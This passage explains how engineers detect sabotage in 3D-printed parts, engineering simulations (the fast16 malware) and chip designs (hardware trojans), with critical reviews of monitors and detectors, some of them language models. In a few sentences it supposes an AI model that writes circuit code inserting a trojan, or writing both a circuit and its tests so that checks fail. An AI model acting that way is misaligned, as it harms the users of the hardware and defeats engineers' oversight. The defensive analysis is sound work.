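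The models in this trial were inexpensive, and stronger models may do better. Language models are also starting to write toolpaths. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) describes systems that turn plain-language requests into instructions for milling machines, and argues that an independent check must follow. Its proposed check is meant to prevent collisions inside the machine, so a weak part could pass it. A strength check also needs to be independent, because a language model that reviews its own toolpath could fail at both tasks for the same reason.

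### What printers check for themselves

Rossel, Mladenov and colleagues found that printers do little to reject harmful files (*Security Implications of Malicious G-Codes in 3D Printing*, USENIX Security 2025). They collected 593 commands from the documentation of printer makers and software projects, and judged that an attacker could misuse 278 of them to steal information, disable a printer or alter a part.

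The researchers then tried a selection of attacks on four printers and four control boards with default settings. Most of the attacks that altered parts worked. Two of the printers had limits on overheating, but these protect the machine and do little to protect the strength of the part. Only one printer, the Ultimaker S3, was noticeably more secure. It blocked several attacks, and others required more access. The researchers attribute this to its maker following general security standards and giving each user or program only the access it needs.

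Part of the trouble is that printers receive ordinary printing instructions and changes to their configuration through the same channel, with the same privileges. There is also no complete list of what a normal file may contain. Rossel and colleagues examined 10,464 files from slicers and a website where people share designs, and found 344 different commands in use, 118 of them undocumented. They found no established security practices for the industry, and no agreement on whether the makers of printers, slicers or control software should fix the problems.

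Of the 278 risky commands, 162 appeared in none of the 10,000 files from the sharing website, so manufacturers could probably disable many of them without much inconvenience. Rossel and colleagues also released a free scanner that lists the potentially dangerous commands in a file and explains the risk. Printers may soon have to screen files for a different reason. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) describes legislation in two US states that could require technology to block the printing of guns.

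However, a list of risky commands is little help against the sabotage in the blind test. Every print needs the basic commands that move the print head and feed the plastic, so manufacturers cannot disable them, and the same commands can produce a strong bracket or a weak one. Rossel and colleagues recommend research on detecting such manipulation both before and during printing.

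## Monitoring the printer while it works

A correct toolpath can still produce a bad part, because the printer may not follow it. The printer's built-in program, called firmware, turns each line of the toolpath into electric currents for the motors and heaters. Someone who alters the firmware can weaken a part while the screen shows a normal job. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check the printer through side channels such as its sound and power use.

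Most of these methods follow the same steps. An engineer prints a part known to be good and records the sound, the motor currents or the movement from start to finish. This recording is the golden reference. Software reduces it to a signature, a shorter set of numbers that still distinguishes this job from others. When the workshop prints the part again, the software computes a new signature, lines it up with the old one and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set threshold.

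Sound is easy to record because a microphone needs no connection to the printer. *Detecting Cyber-Physical Attacks in Additive Manufacturing using Digital Audio Signing* (2017) proposed checking prints this way, citing the drone attack as a reason. But other machines in the workshop can drown out the printer, and an acoustic system from 2016 detected only 77.45% of altered objects, according to *Power Consumption-based Detection of Sabotage Attacks in Additive Manufacturing* (Moore, Gatlin and colleagues, 2017), which measured the motor currents instead.

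### Measuring the motor currents

A desktop printer usually has four motors. The X and Y motors move the print head horizontally, the Z motor changes the height, and the extruder motor feeds the plastic. Each oscillation of the current turns a motor by a small fixed amount, so a recording of the current shows how the motor moved. Altered firmware can display false readings, but it still has to send current to a motor to turn it.

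Moore and colleagues clamped a probe around a motor's wire and sent the readings to a separate computer that had no connection to the printer or its network, so an intruder who controlled the printer could not reach the monitor.

The test object was a ten-layer cube with a honeycomb interior, which took about 75 seconds to print. The researchers made at least ten clean recordings for each motor. They then made deliberately small changes to individual commands in the toolpath and recorded each altered version at least three times per motor. A cavity in the design file usually alters much more of the toolpath, because the slicer has to route around it.

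The software subtracted a clean recording from each new one and raised an alarm when the difference exceeded the highest standard deviation among the clean recordings by more than 0.1 amperes.

| Change to the toolpath | X and Y motors | Z motor | Extruder motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A movement added | Alarm | Visible, no alarm | Visible, no alarm |
| A movement removed | Alarm | Visible, no alarm | Visible, no alarm |
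| Movements swapped | Alarm | Visible, no alarm | Visible, no alarm |
| Plastic left out during a movement | Not affected | Not affected | Visible, no alarm |

"Visible" means that a person could see the change in a plot of the current, although the software raised no alarm.

The method is sensitive to added and missing movements because they delay or advance everything that follows. The current in a moving motor is roughly a sine wave. If the new recording lags the old one by τ seconds, the difference between them reaches 2A·|sin(πfτ)|, where A is the wave's amplitude and f is its frequency. At 100 oscillations per second, a lag of 5 milliseconds produces the largest possible difference, 2A. In the test, one added movement raised the difference from below 0.5 amperes to nearly 2.

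When plastic is left out, the print head still makes every movement on time, and only the extruder motor pauses. The motor's current already varied so much between clean prints that the change from the pause stayed below the threshold. The file comparisons in the blind test missed an even reduction in plastic for a similar reason.

Moore and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0%, but this is weak evidence because they set the threshold from the clean recordings and had only about ten per motor. Even if ten new prints produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

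Later work suggests that power monitoring missed changes in plastic flow partly because of the detection program's settings. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Enhancing Power Side-Channel Detection of Attacks to Additive Manufacturing Systems*, describes tuning the program until it caught these changes and a kind of hidden void, both of which researchers had thought the method could not detect.

### Layer changes and slow drift

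Sensitivity to timing is also a problem, because two clean prints of the same file can drift apart by a few milliseconds. *Trustworthy Cyber Physical Additive Manufacturing with Untrusted Controllers* criticizes the 2017 method for ignoring this drift. It adds that the motor wires are very hard to reach in many commercial printers.

Much the same team (Gatlin, Belikovetsky and colleagues) published an improved version in 2019 in *Detecting sabotage attacks in additive manufacturing using actuator power signatures*. The new software uses the Z motor's current to find when each layer begins. It also compares signatures instead of raw currents, and can report whether a layer is extra, missing or different.

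According to Ben-Gurion University's *Actuator Power Signatures Defend Against Additive Manufacturing Sabotage Attacks*, the improved method detected every change the researchers made to movement commands, including those for Z movements. The account gives no false-alarm rate.

The paper describes several limits of its method. A layer change is so short that the software gets only two or three measurement windows from it, too few to tell tampering from a chance fluctuation. The method also works only on open-loop printers, which send current to the motors without checking where the print head is. A closed-loop printer keeps correcting the print head's position, so the current can differ between two good prints, and a monitor would have to record the correction signals as well.

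Slow drift was another problem the researchers left to future work. A long series of slight changes can alter the part while staying below the threshold at every moment. Averaging many measurements might help. If clean measurements scatter around the reference with a standard deviation of 1, and tampering shifts them all by 0.2, no single measurement would reveal the shift. The average of 400 independent measurements has a standard deviation of only 1/√400, or 0.05, so the shift would be four times that and easy to see. But clean printers also drift as motors warm up and belts wear, and averaging doesn't remove that drift.

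### Monitoring without a recording of each part

A reference recording is valid only for one part on one model of printer. That suits a factory making thousands of identical brackets, but a workshop that prints each part once could never use its recordings. Motor currents also don't show whether the plastic was at the right temperature.

*WattShield* (Ahsan and Ahmed, 2025) addressed both problems by using the toolpath as the reference. Its software calculates from the toolpath how long each movement should take, given the printer's speed and acceleration. One sensor measures the current the whole printer draws 100 times a second. From these readings, a trained classifier identifies whether the print head is moving, the bed is moving or the motors are idle. After every five commands, the system compares the measured durations with the calculated ones. It estimates temperature from how long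 a heater runs before it starts switching on and off to hold a steady temperature. One profile should work for all printers of the same model.

Ahsan and Ahmed tested nine published firmware attacks on one Ultimaker 2+ printer and report that WattShield detected all of them, but only five set off an alert. These five involved wrong temperatures, an extra outer wall and movements that were too fast. The other four, including an overheated nozzle and the theft of a design through a memory card, appeared only in an activity log. To notice the overheating, someone would have to read the log and realize that the nozzle should not have been hot at that time.

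The paper's 97% accuracy figure is the share of moments that the classifier labelled correctly, and its 96% figure describes how close the temperature estimates came to the true values. Neither is a detection rate. In one test the bed was at 50°C and the system estimated 47.7°C, which is about 95% accurate by the paper's measure. The same error would be a much smaller percentage in kelvin, so the percentage means little. More importantly, the estimate was close enough to expose firmware that was reporting a false temperature.

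The paper reports no false-alarm rate, and its thresholds come from few measurements. The threshold for print-head timing is the largest error in a table of five test movements. If errors in later movements vary in the same way, a sixth normal movement would have about a one-in-six chance of exceeding that threshold. A real print has thousands of movements, so false alarms could be common.

WattShield also can't detect changes in the plastic feed, because the extruder motor leaves no usable trace in the total current. It detected the attack that sped up the print head only because the movements finished early. Ahsan and Ahmed suggest adding a microphone.

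*Firewall3D* (Ghazi Asgar and Reddy, July 2026) uses more sensors. The device monitors the motor currents, the nozzle and bed temperatures, the cooling fans and the switches that mark the end of each axis. It compares these signals with what the toolpath calls for and can stop the print. The abstract describes effective detection of "a wide range of firmware attacks" but gives no test conditions, detection rate or false-alarm rate.

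Fabbaloo's *Firewall3D Watches Printer Hardware for Firmware Tampering* (2026) explains why a separate device is useful. Printers usually enforce their limits on heat and movement in firmware, so an attacker who replaces the firmware can remove those limits.

False alarms do more harm when the monitoring device stops prints automatically. If it wrongly stops 1% of sound prints and one print in 10,000 is sabotaged, the workshop would lose about 100 good parts for every sabotaged print. That may be acceptable for small plastic parts but not for a metal part that takes three days to print.

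### Using the printer's own logs

A cheaper option is to analyse the logs that many printers already keep. *Engineering Attack Vectors and Detecting Anomalies in Additive Manufacturing* (Hasan and colleagues, January 2026) uses logs of the job's progress, temperatures, processor load and the traffic between the printer's computer and its motor controller. The detector compares these with logs from untampered prints, so it needs neither the original design nor a clean toolpath.

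The software turns each log entry into a line of text, which a small language model converts into 384 numbers. Another network reduces these to 128. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and then rebuild it, trains on 98,720 samples from clean prints. It rebuilds unfamiliar data less accurately, so a large error suggests that something unusual has happened.

The researchers sabotaged prints on two Creality desktop printers in five ways, including using too little plastic, adding hidden cavities and changing the dimensions. The detector flagged 96.14% of the samples from sabotaged prints and 5.01% of the clean samples. The false-alarm rate is close to 5% because the researchers set the threshold at the error that 95% of clean samples stay below.

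Each sample covers a short stretch of a print, and the paper gives no rates for whole prints. If a clean print produced 100 samples, about five would be flagged on average. A workshop could wait to raise an alarm until, say, more than 20 samples were flagged. This would nearly eliminate false alarms if the false flags occurred at random. It would work less well if they clustered in particular prints, for example because an unusual but harmless shape kept the processor busy.

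Some of the sabotage was also easy to detect by other means. On one printer, a correctly printed part weighed 6.03 grams and a part with too little plastic weighed 4.32 grams, or 28% less. Anyone who knew the right weight could have caught that with a kitchen scale. The published rates don't show how well the detector would work on a much smaller reduction.

Hasan and colleagues assume an attacker with full administrative access to the computer that runs the printer. A more basic concern is that such an attacker could probably falsify the logs, whereas a probe on the motor wires would still give a true reading. The researchers acknowledge that some manufacturers don't make suitable logs available and that sabotage may go unnoticed if it barely changes the logs.

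### When the printer follows a bad design

The method of Gatlin and colleagues would probably have flagged the sabotaged drone propeller if the owner had recorded the motor currents while printing an unaltered copy before the intrusion, because changing the propeller's shape changed the toolpath. If the owner had made the first recording after the intrusion, the weakened propeller would have become the reference and every later copy would have passed.

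WattShield and Firewall3D would have passed the weakened propeller in both cases, because the printer followed the toolpath correctly. The log-based detector might have flagged the print, but only if its logs looked different from those of an ordinary part. An AI system that designs a weak bracket from the start poses the same problem.

Ahsan and Ahmed point out that methods using a reference print assume that nobody tampered with that print. Their own system avoids this assumption but requires a trustworthy toolpath. It was also trained to estimate temperatures from the printer's own readings, so the firmware had to be sound during training.

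Moore and colleagues' partial answer is to test the reference prints to destruction. An engineer records the currents while printing several copies, then breaks or cuts them up to check their strength and shape. If they pass, a matching recording from a later print is evidence that the printer made the same movements as it did for parts known to be strong. A signature on the design file can't show that, because the printer may not have followed the file.

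Destroying the reference prints is a reasonable expense for a long production run, but it makes little sense for a medical implant shaped to fit one patient, since the workshop would have to print and destroy several copies to deliver one.

### Correcting a shape without the original file

Researchers at Rutgers University and elsewhere have tried to remove the need for a correct file. In *Operational resilience of additively manufactured parts to stealthy cyberphysical attacks*, Cleeman, Jackson and colleagues (2025) describe two "digital twins", computer models of a physical object or process. One corrects the shape of the part and the other corrects the printing process. They aim to keep production going during an attack. In *Rutgers Team Develops Dual Digital Twin Approach to Strengthen Cybersecurity in AM*, Steiner (2026) reports that Rajiv Malhotra, one of the researchers, says the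 usual response is to shut production down and that restarting can take weeks.

The geometric twin uses a "physical-field-driven soft sensor" and topology optimization in place of the original design. A soft sensor is software that estimates a quantity that isn't measured directly, using other measurements or calculations. A physical field is a quantity that varies from point to point, such as stress or temperature, although the paper's abstract doesn't specify which one the twin uses. Topology optimization calculates where a part needs material to do its job, usually to carry given loads with as little weight as possible.

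Physics can reveal some flaws without a correct drawing. The abstract gives the example of a missing fillet (a rounded inside corner that spreads stress). For a notch of depth a whose tip has radius ρ, the peak stress is roughly 1 + 2√(a/ρ) times the stress in the surrounding material. With a depth of 4 mm, reducing the radius from 4 mm to 1 mm raises that factor from 3 to 5. If the field is stress, software could find the peak and round the corner again without access to the original design.

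In that case the software would need the loads the part must withstand instead of a reference file. It might then correct a design that was weak from the start, which none of the printer monitors can do. But if it were correcting a pump bracket, it would not account for vibration that nobody had specified. It could also spoil a good design. Some machines contain a pin that is meant to break before an expensive gearbox does, and software that optimized only for strength would make the pin stronger.

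The process twin deals with local defects such as voids, which an attacker can cause by changing the printer's settings. It measures the defects as they form and adjusts the process to disrupt them, using a controller trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Cleeman and colleagues report that this worked even when an attack changed settings the controller could not adjust.

They tested the system on a real printing set-up and report that the geometric twin corrected defects without the original file or any knowledge of which features the attack had changed. The abstract gives voids and missing fillets as examples of the two kinds of flaw, but it doesn't include a full list of the flaws tested, a success rate, or how often the system altered sound parts. The rate of false corrections matters more than the rate of false alarms in an ordinary monitor, because a false correction changes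 the part.

The twins also depend on trustworthy measurements. Steiner reports that the team has left attacks on sensor signals to future work. Until someone solves that problem, an attacker who can falsify the readings might cause the system to make corrections that damage a sound part.

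## fast16, malware that falsified engineering simulations

Engineers often approve a design before there is a part to measure, by calculating how the part would behave and comparing the result with the specification. Testing the pump bracket with four rib thicknesses in three plastics under five loads would mean 60 combinations, and breaking three printed copies for each would take 180 brackets. A computer can probably run all 60 simulations in an afternoon. Nobody can afford to build and break dozens of versions of a car or a dam, so engineers choose those designs by simulation and confirm them with a few physical tests, if any.

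A simulation is also one of the few checks against the specification, so a false result can let a weak design pass. Suppose the bracket's plastic can safely bear a stress of 25 megapascals (MPa) and the true peak stress is 30 MPa. If the software reports 24 MPa, the design passes, and later comparisons with the CAD model won't reveal the weakness.

The opposite error is harder to discover. If the true stress is 20 MPa and the software reports 26, the engineers reject a good bracket, then make it thicker and heavier or give up on it. A load test would expose an understated stress, but engineers rarely test a bracket they have already rejected. The fast16 malware falsified simulations, and it may have been meant to make good designs look bad.

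### How it came to light

The security company SentinelOne published the first analysis in April 2026. According to SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the core components date from 2005. Someone later uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs. The Hacker News dates the upload to 8 October 2016, but the journalist Kim Zetter puts it a year later in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*.

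In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed software that the agency's operators might find on a computer they had hacked, so that they could avoid interfering with someone else's operation. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

When SentinelOne published its report, only one antivirus program on VirusTotal flagged fast16's main file, and with limited confidence. Antivirus programs largely compare files with known malware, and nobody had yet described fast16. The malware also did not spread on its own to computers where it found any of 18 security products.

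Zetter reports that Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found the sample in 2019 but could not work out its purpose for years. He and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher, eventually worked it out with the help of AI. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, which relays SentinelOne's account, says that AI cut three weeks of expert work to eight to ten hours. On their own, the leading models of early 2026 only classified fast16 as a rootkit, a tool that hides an intruder's presence. Most human analysts had made the same first guess.

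SentinelOne then turned the investigation into an eight-stage test for AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in the summer, making some serious errors that it later corrected. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) says that two of six model families finished, and that an automated check reported "no failures" on a wrong conclusion. The test started from a file that people had already identified as suspicious, whereas an engineer with a puzzling simulation result would first have to suspect the computer.

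### Correct answers almost everywhere

In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that the malware targeted two programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate things like car crashes and the behaviour of materials. The malware altered results in only one narrow class of simulation. Fountain (2026) reported in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program* that the suspected target was Iran's nuclear programme.

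Narrow targeting makes routine checks of the software much less useful. Engineers often test a simulation program on problems with known answers, such as how far a simple beam bends under a weight. An infected copy would have passed these tests, because the malware did not change the results of ordinary problems. A colleague simulating a car crash on the same computer would also have gotten correct results.

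Comparing the program with its maker's original might not have revealed the sabotage either. SentinelOne found that fast16 altered the program in memory as it loaded and left the stored copy unchanged, so checking that copy's checksum on a clean computer would have shown nothing wrong.

### Whether the users noticed

Symantec says the false results might have looked reasonable to a layman, but an expert could have spotted inconsistencies. The malware changed individual output values, which might then no longer fit other values in the same simulation.

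The bracket can illustrate this kind of check. For small loads, the stress in a material equals its stiffness times the fraction by which it stretches. A plastic with a stiffness of 2,000 MPa that stretches by 1% is therefore under a stress of 20 MPa. If the software reports a 1% stretch but a stress of only 16 MPa, an engineer who divides the stress by the stretch gets a stiffness of 1,600 MPa, which doesn't match the plastic's 2,000 MPa. This check doesn't require a second computer or a golden reference, but someone has to do the division, and the check misses the error if the stress and the stretch are wrong by the same proportion.

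David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter that small changes would probably not have looked unusual on a graph. He expects the engineers noticed disappointing results and kept trying to fix their design. Vikram Thakur of Symantec added that people in 2005 still mostly trusted their computers.

Some evidence suggests that the users suspected the simulation software. Fast16 contained separate support for up to ten versions of the targeted programs, and the attackers seem to have added support for one older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users saw something odd and went back to the older version, and that the attackers then added support for it. The company calls this evidence anecdotal, and it depends on the inferred order of the additions being correct. The attackers could also have added the older version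 to target a second team that had never upgraded.

If the users did switch versions, that was a sensible test, because a fault in the new version should disappear in the old one. Once the attackers had targeted both versions, the same bad result would have appeared in each, and the engineers would have had more reason to blame their own design.

### Who made it, and whether it did harm

Nobody has proved who made fast16. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* says that the United States may have developed it. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls it "almost certainly state-sponsored, probably US in origin", and Zetter thinks the United States, Israel or another ally probably made it. Their case rests partly on the leaked list, which is good evidence that the NSA knew about fast16, but the agency could have known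 about an ally's tool.

The Chinese security company Antiy attributes fast16 to the US government outright. Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, published in April, praises SentinelOne's technical work but objects to its account of the history and to the timing of its report.

The historical objection concerns Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges. SentinelOne wrote that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet. Antiy replies that 2010 is only the year researchers discovered Stuxnet, that attackers had planted an early version in 2007, and that preparations were under way by 2005. Zetter also describes the two operations as contemporaneous. Antiy seems to be right, although it accepts that the attackers deployed fast16 first.

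Antiy also argues that SentinelOne released the report during a tense period in the Middle East to intimidate opponents of the United States. Its evidence, the timing and SentinelOne's ties to the US government, is circumstantial. SentinelOne's motive would not change what the malware did, and Antiy treats the two questions separately.

The harm is even less certain. SentinelOne warned that false calculations could slow research, wear out machinery or contribute to a catastrophe, and Antiy wrote about weakened bridges and dams. Albright strongly doubts that wrong results reached a real system. He expects the malware mostly wasted time and damaged morale. Symantec also thinks delay was the likely effect, but says it is unclear how the users reacted. Zetter adds that nobody knows whether the users found the malware.

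The idea that fast16 was meant to weaken bridges and dams has lost much of its support since April. It was based on SentinelOne's early list of possible targets, which included PKPM, a Chinese structural design program, and MOHID, a water-modeling program. According to Red Sky Alliance, further analysis found that fast16 would change these two programs only haphazardly, and that it probably affects them only because they contain code similar to LS-DYNA's.

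### Two checks with the same fault

SentinelOne says that checking the calculation on a separate system would have foiled the sabotage, but a second computer on the same network could give the same wrong answer because fast16 copied itself to other computers there. Symantec found that the attackers had built fast16 to stay inside that network, which made outsiders less likely to come across it.

This is a common-cause failure. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of flawed designs. If the checks are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so 10 out of 1,000 flawed designs get through. If they miss the same designs because they share a fault, the second check adds nothing and 100 get through.

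Even a minor shared cause of misses removes much of the benefit of combining checks. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of flaws, 1% because of a shared cause and 9% independently. Together they miss about 0.01 + 0.09², or 1.8%. A third check with the same shared fault lowers this only to about 1.1%, and adding more such checks can never bring it below 1%. At that point, it is better to spend the money on one check of a different kind.

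A saboteur can deliberately introduce the same fault into two engineering checks, something that ordinarily happens by accident, for example when two teams buy the same software. The engineers may then be worse off than with a single check, because two matching results make a false answer look more trustworthy.

### What independent recomputation requires

The second calculation has to run on a computer that an intruder in the first network can't reach. That computer needs different administrator passwords and software installed from a trusted copy. Engineers should transfer only the description of the problem, because copying the whole working folder could carry an infection across. Symantec doesn't know whether a modern version of fast16 exists. It advises companies to look for unfamiliar drivers (low-level programs that load with the operating system) and to block unapproved software.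 These measures protect each computer, but they don't independently check the result of the calculation.

Using different software for cross-checks also helps, because a fault in one program is less likely to appear in another. A different brand name is not enough, though, because the same malware can target both programs, as fast16 did with LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. Those two now also belong to the same company, Ansys.

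Two simulation programs rarely agree exactly, even when both work correctly, partly because they divide the part into pieces differently. If their results for the bracket normally differ by up to 5%, comparing them can't reveal a result falsified by 3%. The engineers should decide how large a difference to accept before they see the results, or they may excuse a larger one.

A hand calculation is cruder but shares very little with the simulator. If the bracket's arm is a plain bar fixed at one end, the highest bending stress is 6FL/(bh²), where F is the force, L the distance from the wall, b the width and h the thickness. A 20 kg pump exerts a force of about 196 newtons, so if it hangs 50 mm from the wall on an arm 30 mm wide and 10 mm thick, the stress is 19.6 MPa. A simulated stress of 12 MPa for the same arm would need an explanation. The formula ignores sharp corners and bolt holes, so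 it can catch only large errors.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' guide to verification and validation in computational solid mechanics distinguishes between the two terms. Verification means checking that the software solves its equations correctly. Validation means comparing the results with physical experiments to find out how well they match the real world for the intended use. A second simulation can help with verification, but two untampered simulators will still produce the same wrong answer if someone gives both the wrong load.

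To check the bracket, an engineer could glue a strain gauge to its arm, hang the pump from the arm and compare the measured stretch with the predicted 1%. A strain gauge is a thin foil whose electrical resistance changes as it stretches. This measurement also tests the simulator, whereas a simple load test shows only whether the bracket holds. The measurement must be made under the conditions that matter for the design, because software infected by malware like fast16 can give accurate results under other conditions.

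Albright thinks the suspected victims ran only simulations and had no physical tests to compare them with. A workshop that can test its parts should also build a few brackets that the simulation rejected. If those brackets are strong enough, the simulator may be making good designs look bad.

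## Hardware trojans and the tools that search circuit code for them

Like fast16, which altered only one narrow class of simulation, a hardware trojan does nothing unusual most of the time.

### Trigger and payload

Suppose someone adds a trojan to the charging controller. Its trigger is a particular 64-bit value at an input, and its payload switches off the temperature limit. Until that value arrives, the controller works as specified and passes every test that doesn't include it. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts payloads into four kinds: those that change what a circuit does, leak information, disable the circuit or degrade its performance.

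Random testing has almost no chance of finding such a trigger. A match takes 2^64 tests on average, which at a billion per second is 585 years, the same as an exhaustive test of the 32-bit adder. A full day of testing at that speed would have about a 1 in 210,000 chance of finding the trigger. A 32-bit trigger would take only 4.3 seconds on average. Simulating a large chip in software is far slower, though, and at 1,000 tests per second even the 32-bit trigger would take about 50 days.

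Some public examples have even rarer triggers. *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) mentions activation probabilities as low as 6.4 × 10^-23. If each test had that chance of activating the trojan, triggering it would take about 500,000 years on average at a billion tests per second.

Engineers also choose some test inputs deliberately, such as a temperature just above the limit. But the value a saboteur picks isn't in the specification, so nobody has a reason to try it. Proof methods can cover every input, but only for requirements somebody has written down.

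The saboteur could be a supplier, since many chips combine ready-made blocks from several companies. It could also be an AI model that writes RTL, whether or not anyone asked it to insert a trojan. Comparing the finished chip with its layout wouldn't reveal a trojan that was already in the RTL.

A strong reason to search before manufacture is that a chip can't easily be repaired afterwards. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) reports that Intel spent $500 million replacing five million Pentium processors because of an honest design mistake.

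### Looking for idle logic

A trojan that escapes a design's tests has no visible effect while they run, so circuitry that has no effect during testing may be part of a trojan. Hicks and colleagues used this idea in a method called unused circuit identification (UCI), which runs the engineers' existing tests and flags any circuitry that never affects an output. UCI is stricter than measuring how much of the code the tests exercise, because a line can run during a test without its malicious part having any effect.

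Legitimate circuits can also appear idle during testing. The charging controller's temperature cut-off, much like a trojan, responds to a rare condition with a drastic action. If no test raises the temperature enough to trigger the cut-off, UCI will flag it.

Hicks and colleagues expected such false alarms and built a system called BlueChip to make them less disruptive. BlueChip removes the flagged circuitry from a processor and adds a detector that triggers software whenever the missing circuitry would have been active. The software computes the result another way, so a false alarm slows the processor down but doesn't stop it.

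In tests on a SPARC processor, BlueChip stopped all three trojans and slowed the processor only slightly. Three successes are weak evidence of a high detection rate, though, because a method that catches only 37% of trojans would still catch three in a row about one time in 20. A simple charging controller has no software to do the work of a missing circuit, so an engineer would have to examine every flagged part.

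UCI effectively uses the test suite as its reference. Hicks and colleagues assume that a separate group of engineers runs the final tests and that the saboteur can't influence them. That assumption fails if one AI system writes both the circuit and its tests.

A later tool called FANCI measures how much each wire can influence the wires it feeds, without depending on tests. Its measure is called a control value. For an input to a small circuit, this is the fraction of all possible input combinations in which flipping that input changes the output.

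In a gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, each input has a control value of 1/2. The lowest bit of a sum changes whenever the lowest bit of either number changes, so those two input bits each have a control value of 1. In a circuit that recognizes one 64-bit value, flipping a bit changes the output only if the other 63 bits already match, so each bit has a control value of 1/2^63, or about 10^-19. FANCI estimates these fractions from a sample of rows, because the full table would be far too large, and flags wires whose inputs have unusually little influence.

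In 2013 FANCI's developers at Columbia University tested it in a public contest, which Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues (2014) describe in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*. Red teams from several continents hid one trojan in each design they submitted. They could invent their own designs, so the blue team often had no familiar version to compare them with. The blue team had about three days to run FANCI and spent roughly an hour per design examining what it flagged.

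FANCI detected every stealthy trojan but only a few of the frequently active ones, which it isn't meant to find. Waksman and colleagues recommend combining it with ordinary testing. The methods complement each other because a saboteur who makes a trojan more active to escape FANCI also makes it more likely to show up in a test. Someone still has to write a test that checks the behaviour the trojan changes.

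Every design in the contest contained a trojan, so the contest could not measure how often FANCI flags a clean design. FANCI's developers expect it to flag harmless circuits as well, and an engineer would have to sort those out. The contest rules originally limited designs to 10,000 gates. If one engineer could check the flagged circuits in a design of that size in an hour, and the work grew in proportion to the number of gates, a chip with 50 million gates would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years.

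VeriTrust, also from 2013, looks for inputs that seem unnecessary to a circuit's normal function, because a dormant trigger does not affect that function. Faruque and colleagues note that both FANCI and VeriTrust still require manual analysis. Researchers later built trojans that the early tools missed.

### A hundred public trojans

Companies rarely publish trojans they find in their own chips, so most researchers use Trust-Hub, a public collection of about a hundred trojans, largely made by hand. It lets different groups test their tools on the same circuits. But researchers also train detectors on it, and a detector can then score well by learning the habits of the few people who made the collection.

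GNN4TJ, a prominent example published in 2021, turns RTL code into a graph that shows which signals and operations feed into which others. A graph neural network then updates the numbers attached to each point using those of its neighbours, and combines them all to classify the whole design as clean or trojaned. The network learns from clean and trojaned examples, so it doesn't need a golden reference for the design it is checking.

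Faruque and colleagues list GNN4TJ's published results as 92% precision (the share of flagged items that contain a trojan) and 97% recall (the detection rate). Those figures are excellent, but the original GNN4TJ learned from only 23 public designs, according to *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

### Language models that read the code

A language model can read RTL without turning it into a graph. Faruque and colleagues gave three language models from 2024 a list of suspicious features and asked them to find trojans in 14 designs. The designs were altered versions of a memory controller, a communication module and an encryption circuit. The longest of the three originals had 768 lines of code.

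GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro found all 14 trojans with no false reports. Llama 3.1 also found all 14 but made four false reports. The researchers then renamed the variables and restructured the code to check whether the models had merely recognized public designs from their training. Gemini still found all 14, while the other two found 12 each, and Llama's false reports rose to six.

All 14 designs contained a trojan, so a program that answered "yes" every time would also have scored 14 out of 14. The models did have to point to a part of the trojan, which makes the result more informative than a yes-or-no answer, but only 32% of the lines that GPT-4o identified as payload in the original designs were payload. The list of suspicious features also came from Trust-Hub, so the test wasn't independent of that collection.

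TrojanLoC addresses the shortage of examples with a much larger collection. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write trojaned versions of about 4,000 clean circuits, producing more than 17,000 trojaned designs. Their detector uses a language model trained on circuit code to turn each design into a list of numbers. A simpler program then learns from these lists to tell clean designs from trojaned ones.

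The researchers removed comments and variable names that gave the trojans away, then tested several detectors on designs they had held back from training. The table gives the published detection rates, but the false-alarm rates are estimates. Because about 80% of the designs contained trojans, a detector with detection rate d and precision p has a false-alarm rate of about 4d(1/p − 1).

| Detector | Detection rate | Estimated false-alarm rate |
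|---|---|---|
| GNN4TJ | 20% | 41% |
| TrojanSAINT, a graph network for netlists | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 4% |
| TrojanLoC, one of the best versions | 99% | 4% |

On this test, GNN4TJ apparently flagged clean designs about twice as often as trojaned ones, which is worse than random guessing. It also couldn't process 14% of the designs. GPT-4o did far better without special training, and newer language models would probably do even better.

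If one design in 1,000 contained a trojan, only about 2% of TrojanLoC's flags would be correct, because trojans would be much rarer than in the test set, where its precision was 99%. TrojanLoC also ranks individual lines by how suspicious they are, and the real trojan lines were consistently in the top 3–5%. An engineer could therefore check a flagged 10,000-line design by reading 300 to 500 lines.

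A more serious concern is that TrojanLoC may have learned partly to recognize GPT-4.1's style, because GPT-4.1 had edited every trojaned design and none of the clean ones. That would inflate the detector's score. If an AI model wrote all of a company's circuits, this clue would disappear, or the detector might flag every circuit. A fairer test would also include clean designs that GPT-4.1 had edited for harmless reasons.

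### New trojans and larger chips

TrojanGYM, published in January 2026, used language models to write trojans unlike those in Trust-Hub, then tested detectors on them. GNN4TJ found none of the hardest new examples, while a rebuilt version found 60%.

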